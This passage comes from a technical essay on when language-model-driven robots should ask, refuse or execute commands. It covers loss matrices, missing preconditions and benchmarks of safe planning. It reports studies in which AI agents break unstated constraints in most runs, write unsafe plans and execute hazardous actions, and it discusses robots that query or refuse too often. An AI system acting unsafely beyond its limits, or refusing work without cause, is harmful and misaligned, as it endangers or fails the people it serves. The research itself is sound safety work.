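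This rule is attractive mainly because people can inspect and change the value judgment behind it. A workshop that dislikes interruptions can raise the penalty for asking a question without retraining anything. If it raises the penalty for unsafe execution, the robot asks more often but doesn't refuse more often.

The second row of the table is worrying, however, because the robot starts despite a 4% chance that the order is unsafe. It does so because the matrix treats an unsafe execution as no worse than twenty unnecessary questions. If the workshop treated a serious injury as being as bad as 10,000 unnecessary questions, the robot could start only when the probability of "unsafe" was below about one in 10,000. The rule can use a threshold that low, but nobody can check such a small probability with the few hundred labelled examples that CATWAY uses. This is another reason to leave the protection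 of people to a separate safety function and to use the loss matrix only for the remaining decisions.

### Where CATWAY's probabilities come from

The program calls a language model eleven times for each decision. In ten calls, the model picks which of the four conditions describes the command. In the other, it scores the command's ambiguity, infeasibility and risk between 0 and 1. A formula fitted to 432 labelled household commands combines these answers into a probability for each condition.

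The extra scores are necessary because the ten votes are often unanimous, which makes them a crude measure of confidence. In Derner's calibration data, all ten agreed on 74% to 98% of commands, depending on the model. A program that uses only votes has to leave some probability for conditions that received none, usually by adding a fraction of a vote to each condition. If it adds half a vote, a unanimous vote for "clear" becomes a probability of 87.5% for "clear" and about 4.2% for each of the other three conditions. Executing then has an expected loss of 1.17 and asking has one of 1.00, so the robot asks despite the unanimous vote.

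This happened with two of the six model set-ups that Derner tested, whose vote-only versions never executed a clear command. A slightly smaller fraction of a vote would have had the opposite effect, so a minor statistical setting can make a helpful robot query every order.

### What the CATWAY tests measured

Derner fitted CATWAY on household commands, then tested it unchanged on other household commands, two new settings and a set of smart-home navigation commands from other researchers. One new setting was an assembly cell with a robot arm and ten safety rules, including limits on speed and torque and a rule about who may give orders. The other was a research building with a delivery robot. Derner used three small language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without a short reasoning step.

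The table gives the average loss per command. CATWAY's household loss is 0.28, equivalent to about one unnecessary question for every four commands. The three methods that use the model directly have household losses of 0.57 to 0.83.

| Method | Household | New settings | Smart-home navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Conformal rule based on KnowNo | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
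| Prompt that states the losses | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Model that writes a plan without a check | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 |
| Prompt that asks which action to take | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

CATWAY's advantage over the three direct methods was statistically significant in all 18 household comparisons, but in only 9 of 18 in the new settings and 10 of 18 on the navigation commands. In those last two sets of tests, the prompt that states the losses was often good enough, and it needs one call to the model instead of eleven. The rule based on KnowNo did about as well as CATWAY outside the household, so it can still work well in a new setting even though it loses its formal guarantee there.

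With CATWAY, the robot executed none of the 142 unsafe commands in any of the six set-ups. It refused almost all of them immediately and asked about three. It still did not execute them when a scripted user replied, "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." However, several simpler methods also executed none, including the KnowNo-style rule, and the prompt that states the losses executed only four in its 852 first decisions. These commands were evidently too easy to distinguish a careful method from an adequate one. Because of its caution, CATWAY also executed only 72% of clear household commands immediately, compared with 92% for the prompt that simply asks for an action.

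The tests provide little evidence about the drill because a workshop robot has to decide what to do when nobody has recorded whether the panel is clamped, and Derner's scenes didn't include that problem. The model received text descriptions rather than images, and no robot carried out any plan. In the new settings, the description stated that it was complete and told the model not to infer extra objects or capabilities. If such a scene included a drill, the model could tell from the text whether the panel was clamped. An unsafe command was therefore one that broke a stated rule in a fully described scene. The household scenes were less strict about completeness, but they didn't test hidden clamps either.

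### Why agents seldom ask about missing rules

A method for deciding when to ask helps only if the robot notices that something is missing, and some omissions are much easier to notice than others. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) studied this with software agents that carry out computer tasks such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio. The researchers removed the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (what the agent is not allowed to do) from 48 tasks, or made them vague. The study covered 20,160 runs, using five models, each in four agent programs.

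The agents received no answers to their questions. To estimate how the agents would have performed with answers, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the fully specified task. The table shows the results, in percentages, when the information was missing altogether. With full instructions, the agents completed 77.0% of tasks and obeyed the constraints in 98.7% of runs.

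| Missing information | Completed | Completed, with questions answered | Obeyed constraints | Obeyed constraints, with questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 13.8 | 38.0 | 92.5 | 92.7 |
| Context | 21.0 | 30.6 | 91.9 | 92.6 |
| Constraints | 77.5 | 78.8 | 4.7 | 9.4 |

Answering the agents' questions about goals would have raised completion by about 24 percentage points. Answering their questions when constraints were missing would have raised compliance by fewer than five points, and the agents would still have broken the rules in nine out of ten runs. Agents have a reason to ask about a missing goal because they get stuck without it, but they can finish a job without noticing that a constraint is missing.

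The estimates optimistically assume that every answer would have restored all the missing information. The agents also worked with files, so the percentages don't carry over to robots. The mechanism probably does, because a robot can't choose a drill bit without a width for the hole, but it can drill without knowing that a supervisor should be present. If so, the model's uncertainty is the wrong trigger for asking about protective conditions. The planner should ask whenever a required fact is unknown, however confident the model is about the steps.

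### Asking a person to confirm an assumption

One older method finds such facts by working out how the plan could fail. In *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction*, Boteanu, Arkin and colleagues (2017) translated instructions into temporal logic and treated the task as a game between the robot and its surroundings. A program looked for a strategy that would let the robot succeed whatever the surroundings did within the stated rules. If there was none, the program identified the moves by the surroundings that would make the robot fail and derived an assumption that would rule them out. The robot then asked the user a yes-or-no question about the assumption.

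In one task, the robot had to stack a red cube that had another block on top of it. It asked whether the red cube would remain within reach and whether the user would remove the block on top. If the user said yes, the program added that assumption and tried again to find a strategy, until it found one or the user had rejected every suggestion.

For the drill, the equivalent question would be "Will the panel stay clamped while I drill?" The user doesn't need to know what the robot's plan depends on, because the program works that out. The robot also asks only when the answer could determine whether it has a workable plan. But, as with COCORELI, the robot can ask only about things an engineer has already included in the program.

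The wording of the question about the blue block is also stronger than the formula behind it, which means only that the robot will always see the block again at some later time. A user who says yes presumably means that the block will stay put. The difference matters little for a toy block, but the drill needs the stronger version, a safety formula that requires the clamp to stay closed throughout.

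Boteanu and colleagues demonstrated the method on two tabletop tasks and measured how well the program translated instructions. When they trained and tested it on the same 60 instructions, it fully recovered 42. They don't report how often people confirmed a false assumption.

### When the answer is wrong

Studies often leave out the possibility that a person will answer the robot's question wrongly. KnowNo's guarantee assumes faithful answers, and Derner's test uses scripted ones. But someone in a hurry may say "yes, it's clamped" without looking, particularly if the robot has asked the same question twenty times that morning.

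*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) accounts for the chance that the answer is wrong. In its tests, a model has to find out why a robot failed, and can either name a cause or ask one question first. A scripted answerer replies and is right 80% of the time. Asking then "carries real risk", since a robot that repeats every answer is also right only 80% of the time. A robot that could already name the cause with 90% accuracy would do worse by deferring to the answerer.

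Suppose that 30% of panels are loose and that drilling a loose panel counts as unsafe. Under Derner's loss matrix, the expected loss is 6.0 for executing, 1.3 for asking and 2.8 for refusing, so the robot asks whether the panel is clamped. If the person's answers are again correct 80% of the time, then out of 100 panels the person will say "clamped" for about 56 of the 70 that are clamped and 6 of the 30 that are loose. After hearing "clamped", the robot therefore still faces a worrying 6/62, or nearly 10%, chance that the panel is loose.

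With a 10% probability of "unsafe", the robot would normally ask again under the matrix. But CATWAY allows only one question, after which the robot must execute or refuse. Executing has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of "unsafe" is below one in six. The robot would therefore drill, and about one panel in ten would be loose.

An engineer could prevent this by keeping the original threshold after the answer and having the robot refuse if it still isn't met. Better still, the robot could read a switch in the clamp.

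Answers also depend on what the person can see. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) points out that earlier studies of robots asking for help didn't test how people with different knowledge of the scene respond to the same request. A machinist at the panel can answer the clamp question reliably, but a manager on the telephone probably can't. The robot should therefore record the answer, who gave it and where they were.

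### Questions that are easier to answer

Better-worded questions can reduce mistakes. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) studies commands such as "bring me a drink" when several drinks are in view. The robot asks about one visible feature at a time, choosing the one that should reduce its uncertainty the most.

If four panels are equally likely to be the one the speaker meant, the robot starts with log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. If two panels are steel and two are aluminium, asking about the material leaves two candidates, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the question gains 1 bit of information. If each panel has a label of a different colour, asking about the colour leaves one candidate and gains 2 bits. Asking about size gains nothing if the panels are all the same size.

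When two features would be equally useful, the robot picks the one that people remember more easily. Terashima and colleagues asked 1,200 people to look at a picture of an object, close it and rank the object's features. Text and colour came near the top for most kinds of object, while material and size came near the bottom.

They then tested the questions with crowd workers on scenes where one well-chosen question could show which object the person wanted. With their method, the robot identified the right object in 88.5% of cases, compared with 79.4% when a vision-language model wrote its own question freely and 73.7% when the model had to choose a single feature itself. Their method produced questions such as "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?" The freely written questions tended to be longer and to mix several features.

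The robot still picked the wrong object more than one time in ten. The researchers left recovery from wrong answers to future work and assumed that the camera had found every candidate.

This method suits the choice between two panels because the user already knows which one they mean. But the user has to check whether the panel is clamped, so the robot should ask a question that people can't answer without checking. It's easy to say yes to "Is the panel clamped?" without looking. If the robot instead says "Please push the panel sideways. Does it move?", the answer takes a few seconds longer, but the person does the check that the robot needs. Nobody seems to have measured how much this helps.

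### An experiment that would settle the matter

The necessary experiment would use a real bench, with a blunt tool in place of the drill bit and a dummy hand fitted with sensors, so that mistakes would injure no one. Each command would leave out several things: a value with a safe default, a fact the camera could show, a fact only somebody at the bench could check, and occasionally a fact nobody present could know. The experimenters would know the true state of everything, so they could count wrong guesses and wrong answers separately.

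A trial would give the same commands to robots that infer every missing value, ask about every gap, refuse whenever anything is unknown, follow a loss matrix, or infer only where there is a safe default. Some of the people answering the robots' questions would stand at the bench and others would be in another room. The trial should last several weeks, because people may answer less carefully on the tenth day than on the first.

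The researchers should report exposures to the hazard, spoiled panels, questions, refusals and finished jobs separately, so that each workshop can decide how much weight to give each one. To be 95% confident that fewer than one job in 1,000 starts with a loose panel, the researchers would need to run about 3,000 jobs in which none does, and they would probably need several benches running at once.

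There would be little reason to ask people about speed if robots that infer only safe defaults caused no more exposures than robots that ask about everything. If people at the bench were wrong about the clamp even a few times in a hundred, the workshop should fit a switch instead of having the robot ask. If wrong answers became more common over the weeks, asking too many questions would itself be a safety problem, and designers would have to limit them.

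## Whether a list of preconditions can be complete enough

A robot can ask whether a panel is clamped, or read a switch in the clamp, only because somebody thought of the clamp. Suppose an engineer prepares carefully for the command "Drill a hole at the centre of the panel" by listing the clamp, a clean drilling spot, any existing hole, the people within reach and the speaker's authority. The panel might still be part of a wall with a live cable behind it. Somebody might have just wiped it with solvent, which would meet the requirement for a clean spot but leave vapour that the drill could ignite. Or the panel might be old insulating board that contains asbestos, and drilling would release the fibres.

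The list would still be incomplete with these conditions added, because somebody could be standing on the far side of the wall, where the drill bit comes out. No finite list names everything that could prevent an action or make it dangerous. AI researchers call this the qualification problem, which John McCarthy introduced in 1977. McCarthy's *Circumscription* discusses an old puzzle about crossing a river in a rowing boat. Someone who hears the solution can object that the boat may leak or have no oars. If the puzzle-setter rules that out, the listener can suggest that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

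Later researchers have mostly agreed that a complete list is difficult to write. *Reasoning about Action* (2011) calls listing every possible precondition of an action impractical, and sometimes impossible. The practical questions are whether a list can be good enough for a particular job, and what the robot should do about unlisted conditions.

### Assuming that nothing is abnormal

McCarthy's own answer was to let a program assume that nothing unusual is going on unless it has evidence to the contrary. *Know your exceptions* (2024) gives the general form of such a rule, which for drilling could be:

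∀x ((Clamped(x) ∧ AreaClear(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x)) → SafeToDrill(x))

Any panel x is safe to drill if a clamp holds it, the area around it is clear, and Ab(x), meaning "x is abnormal", is false. Ab covers all the exceptions, so an engineer who later thinks of the cable can add "if a live cable runs behind x, then Ab(x)" without changing the main rule.

The program then assumes as few abnormalities as its facts allow. Suppose two clamped panels stand in clear areas, and the records show a cable behind panel B but contain nothing about what is behind panel A. Given these facts, B must be abnormal and A might be. The program selects the smaller set, {B}, over {A, B}, and concludes that A is safe to drill. If somebody later records a cable behind A, the program withdraws that conclusion.

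People reason about boats in a similar way, and this lets a robot act without first ruling out remote possibilities such as sea monsters. But the program concludes that panel A is safe because nobody has looked behind it, and the closed-world assumption has the same problem. McCarthy describes such conclusions as conjectures that the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. A program could act on the conjecture at once or look for more facts first. A robot with a drill should look first, at least for the exceptions its engineer has named.

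Programs can also derive some preconditions from general rules about the world. If no tool may touch a live conductor, and a drill bit goes through whatever is behind the panel, then drilling requires that no live conductor be there. The same rule covers sawing and nailing. *Reasoning about Action* points out that this solves only a special case, since somebody still has to supply the general rules. If they forgot the rule about conductors, all three actions would lack a precondition.

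### Planning with possible preconditions

Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, who study automated planning, proposed a way to plan when an engineer is unsure which preconditions an action has. In their incomplete models, an action has definite preconditions and "possible preconditions", which may or may not be necessary. The planner searches for a plan that would work in as many versions of the model as possible.

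Suppose the engineer suspects that drilling may also require a backing board, a dust extractor and a cable scan. Each suspicion may be right or wrong, so there are eight (2³) possible models. A plan that omits all three precautions works only in the model where none is necessary. A plan with the backing board and the extractor works in four of the eight, and a plan with all three precautions works in every model. If the engineer can estimate how likely each condition is to matter, the planner can weight the models accordingly.

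This is a sensible way to treat a half-remembered hazard, because the planner can take an easy precaution without waiting for proof that it is necessary. However, a plan can work in all eight models and still release asbestos if nobody suspected that the panel contained it. SafeGate's rule of stopping whenever a hazard matches no template has the same limit, since a language model must identify the hazard before the program can compare it with the templates.

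*On Action Theory Change* (2014) assumes no solution to the qualification problem and studies how to revise a model that has turned out to be wrong. For a workshop, that means engineers keep correcting the list of preconditions, though it is still difficult to find the errors before someone is injured.

### Language models as authors of the list

Language models' broad knowledge of accidents makes them obvious candidates to write the list. Early tests mostly measured whether they could write the notation. In *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs*, Vyas, Graux and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models descriptions of actions and asked for PDDL. Most models wrote valid actions, but far fewer of those actions were equivalent to the reference. When the models described a whole planning problem, the best one matched the reference about 32% of the time. These models date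 from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

Vyas and colleagues scored near misses by dividing the number of differing preconditions and effects by the total number of distinct ones in the two versions, then subtracting the result from 1. The drilling action written out in PDDL earlier has five preconditions and two effects. If a model reproduced everything except "no person is near the panel", it would score 1 − 1/7, or about 86%. It would get the same score if it left out only the condition that there is no hole yet, although that mistake would spoil a panel rather than risk injuring someone.

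A planner also gives no warning when a precondition is missing. It immediately rejects syntax errors, such as the ":preconditions" that some models in the study wrote instead of ":precondition". But an action with too few preconditions runs normally and is easier to use in a plan.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAR*, had language models write PDDL for 30 kinds of drone task, including deliveries and inspections, from descriptions that sometimes left out preconditions or effects. Their program found a similar action to use as an example, had the model reason through the objects, preconditions and effects, and sent any syntax errors back for correction. With the best version, a planner found plans for 95.19% of 270 problems.

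Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a plan that works in the model's version of the world may still fail in the real one, so they tested plans from the generated model in a reference model, and vice versa. Plans made with the reference model worked in the generated model more often than the reverse. Missing preconditions would produce this pattern, because a model that lacks them accepts correct plans as well as some incorrect ones. Wrong effects could also contribute, so the comparison doesn't show how many preconditions were missing.

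*Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether models know the preconditions of a safe action. Each model received a household scene, an action and its safe result, and had to supply the preconditions. GPT-4o scored highest of 13 models, at 60.9%, on actions written specially to deal with hazards, such as unwrapping foil from food before microwaving it. The models also wrote plans, and OpenAI's o1 did best, with 44.75% of its plans both safe and successful. Another 34% of its plans fell short because steps were missing. Every model correctly accepted all of these commands, so acceptance did not indicate whether a model knew how to carry them out safely.

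### Finding conditions that somebody deleted

Newer language models are much better at spotting gaps. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, tested language models on 12 planning models that other researchers had damaged by randomly adding or deleting preconditions and effects. The language models saw only the damaged version and had to infer what was wrong from the names of the actions and facts. The table compares two of the language models, at high reasoning effort, with a conventional repair program. That program also received the example plans used as tests, some of which had to work after the repair and some of which had to fail.

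| Method | Errors found (%) | Suggested repairs that were correct (%) | Tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | 41 | 69 | 100 |
| GLM 5.2 | 83 | 93 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89 | 61 | 65 |

GLM 5.2 balanced the first two measures best, with an F₁ score of 0.87, compared with 0.49 for the conventional program. At default effort, the best score rose from 0.53 among 2025 models to 0.85 among 2026 models. But GLM 5.2 passed only 6% of the tests in one of the 12 domains, and Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher conclude that such models can't yet repair planning models reliably on their own.

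For a safety list, DeepSeek V4 Pro may be the more useful assistant despite its lower overall score. An engineer can delete an unnecessary suggestion in seconds but can't review one that the model never made. The conventional program needs an example of a plan that should fail, so somebody must already know that the plan is dangerous.

Even 89% is probably optimistic for a new workshop. The planning models are public, so the language models may have seen the correct versions in training, as Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher point out. The test also measures whether a model can restore deleted conditions that an expert had written, whereas the asbestos condition was never on the drilling list.

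### Keeping a long list intact

A longer list covers more hazards but gives a language model more to keep track of. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with schedules of 5 to 100 steps for tasks such as baking a cake. The tasks did not involve robots, and the instructions stated which steps must come before others, so the test measures how well a model preserves the conditions it is given but not whether it can discover unstated ones.

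When four language models wrote the schedules directly, 96% of the 5-step schedules were correct, but only 5% of the 100-step schedules were. Averaged over all sizes, the schedules preserved 61% of the required dependencies. When the same models instead translated the instructions into constraints for a scheduling program called CP-SAT, the schedules preserved 99% of the dependencies, and 83% of the 100-step schedules were correct.

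Formal notation alone did not produce this improvement. When the models translated the instructions into PDDL2.1, a version of PDDL that handles durations, they preserved only 10% of the dependencies. CP-SAT needs one statement for "fit the clamp before drilling". PDDL2.1 needs a fact recording that the clamp is on, an effect that makes it true and a precondition that tests it, and the model has to keep these consistent. If it omits one, the planner can still return a plan, which may ignore the clamp. Engineers who let a model draft the list should have it write simple statements that ordinary code then converts into PDDL.

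Zhang and colleagues also changed the requirements partway through some simulated kitchen jobs. When the models rewrote the whole CP-SAT specification after each change, 46.1% of the plans were correct, compared with 84.5% when they updated only what had changed. A workshop that discovers a new hazard should likewise add one condition rather than rewrite the list.

### Whether planners apply the conditions they know

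Even a complete list of preconditions protects people only if the planner follows it. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this in 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 safety risks. Each condition has a trigger, so the program checks it before or after a particular step. For example, a plate must be clean before the robot puts an apple on it, and a stove must be off after use. A robot that wipes the plate after putting the apple on it fails, even though the final state looks fine.

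The main score is the percentage of triggered conditions that the robot met. The table gives this score for three kinds of prompt, along with the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed safely.

| Prompt | Conditions met, GPT-4o | Conditions met, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tasks completed safely, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general reminder about safety | 61.5 | 73.5 | 33.8 |
| An instruction to identify the risks first | 69.1 | 78.5 | 33.8 |
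| The exact conditions | 91.2 | 92.2 | 67.5 |

Telling GPT-4o the conditions doubled the share of tasks it completed safely, while asking it to think of the risks itself left that share unchanged. This is strong evidence for writing conditions down, even if the list will have gaps.

The overall scores also mostly reflect how well models handle what the robot must do after a step, because about three-quarters of the risks are of that kind. With only the general reminder, Gemini 2.5 Pro met 90.5% of those conditions but 30.3% of the ones that had to hold before a step. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can work out from its own past actions that it should turn the stove off, but has to inspect the scene to notice a dirty plate. This weakness matters for drilling because the clamp, the cable and the colleague's hand all have to be checked before the drill starts.

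GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from early 2025, so newer models may do better. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) compares how well nine models judge single actions with how well they write whole plans. The action test has 1,000 examples, half of them unsafe, such as wiping a hot stove burner. The planning test has 243 household jobs, each with at least one safe solution and an average of 12 possible hazards. The models received complete text descriptions, so they couldn't miss a hazard by failing to see it.

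The table gives percentages for four of the models. "With safety help" means that the prompt included written guidelines and examples of safe plans, and the model checked its plan for hazards before submitting it.

| Model | Unsafe actions recognised | Hazard-free plans, no safety help | Hazard-free plans, with safety help | Hazard-free and successful, with safety help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 37.5 | 84.8 | 78.2 |
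| GPT-5 mini | 97.4 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 48.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4 | 31.3 | 72.4 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8 | 28.0 | 50.8 | 30.6 |

Farag and colleagues conclude that models recognise hazards in isolation but struggle to avoid them throughout a plan. Some of that gap comes from small error rates adding up. A model that handles each hazard correctly 97.4% of the time, independently of the others, would handle 12 without a mistake about 73% of the time (0.974¹²). GPT-5 mini managed 70.0% with safety help. The calculation is rough, and Qwen3-32B did better than it predicts, but it suggests that accumulated errors account for much of the failure that remains with help. Without help, GPT-5 mini managed only 30.0%, so it evidently wasn't applying most of its knowledge of the hazards.

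To get 99% of such plans right, a model would have to handle each hazard correctly about 99.92% of the time. An ordinary plan checker such as the Safety Chip doesn't have this problem if its facts are right.

A safe plan can also become unsafe when the robot carries it out. Zhan and colleagues used their rule checker, whose formulas were described earlier, to score both plans and simulated movements. The table gives the scores as percentages.

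| Model | Safe plans | Safe executions | Safe and successful executions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.9 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.9 | 55.0 | 41.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2 | 26.9 | 11.1 |

The two stages used different simulators and tasks, so the drop doesn't measure how much safety the models lose in execution. Zhan and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the coordinates the models chose and to movement software with no safety checks of its own. A plan may correctly include putting a phone on the counter, but the robot may then put it next to water. A drilling plan could satisfy every precondition, and the arm could still swing the bit past somebody's face on the way to the panel.

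Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, acted as a judge to look for such failures, and it missed or misidentified the danger in nearly 83% of the unsafe runs. When the planner tried again with the judge's comments, the share of safe runs rose by 5.2 percentage points, compared with 10.8 points when it instead had the formal checker's report of which rule it had broken and where.

None of these tests shows how often a list omits something important, because a test can score a robot only on the hazards that the test's designers thought of. Lu and colleagues removed risks that were extremely rare or hard to simulate, and Farag and colleagues acknowledge that their 41 causes of hazards may leave out rare ones.

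### A list for a bounded workplace

Safety engineers can reply that a list only has to cover the hazards a competent person could foresee in a particular workplace, and that engineers can make the workplace simple enough for a list to do that.

This is a good reply for a fixed drilling cell, where the engineer shortens the list by changing the workplace until most of the exceptions can't occur. If the robot drills only free-standing panels on an open bench, no cable can run behind them. If the panels come from one supplier, the purchase records can rule out asbestos. Three drill bits, four types of panel and two benches make 24 combinations, and the engineer can examine every one.

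The robot must then check that each job falls within those limits. It can compare a panel's part number with those of the approved panels, which is far easier than establishing that nothing is wrong with the panel. An unfamiliar panel has no approved number, so the robot stops without having to know what makes the panel dangerous.

The reply is weaker wherever people can bring in new things. Even in the fixed cell, somebody may carry in a bottle of solvent. In a home, "drill a hole in the panel" may refer to any wall, and perhaps neither the speaker nor the robot knows what is behind it. Users can also change the tool or the room with one spoken order, and that change can invalidate the approved list just as it can invalidate a protective field. The robot should wait to carry out such an order until somebody has assessed the new combination.

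Some safeguards work even when nobody has listed the cause of the danger. A drill that stops when the resistance on the bit suddenly changes will react to a hidden pipe, a knot in the wood or something nobody has imagined. Good ventilation helps with solvent and many other vapours. Such measures can't replace the list, since ordinary ventilation won't make asbestos safe to drill, but they reduce the harm an omission can do.

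### Counting the hazards nobody listed

Before the robot starts work, engineers could estimate how many hazards they have missed by having two teams write lists independently. Suppose one team names 40 hazards, the other names 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it found the same share of all hazards, there are about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 in total. The combined list has 46, so about four are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The true number of missing hazards is probably higher, because both teams are likely to overlook the same obscure ones.

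Once the robot is working, the most useful measurement would be how often people discover hazards that were not on the list. The robot's records can't provide this, because they cover only the conditions it checks. Independent observers would have to watch a sample of jobs, or review video of them, and note every dangerous condition, even if nobody was hurt.

The Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, would then give the chance that the next dangerous condition is of a new kind. If observers record 400 dangerous conditions and eight kinds have occurred exactly once, that chance is about 8 in 400, or 2%. In a workshop with ten dangerous conditions a week, a new kind would appear roughly every five weeks. That rate might be tolerable for hazards that spoil panels, but not for ones that could kill somebody, so observers should also record how severe each condition is.

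They should also record why the robot didn't prevent each one. If most of the conditions were missing from the list, the workshop needs better lists or tighter limits on what the robot may do. If most were on the list but the planner ignored them or a sensor misread them, adding conditions would achieve little, and the money would be better spent on checking programs and sensors. Researchers would need these figures from several workshops and homes, because a list that is complete enough for a guarded cell may be badly incomplete in a kitchen.
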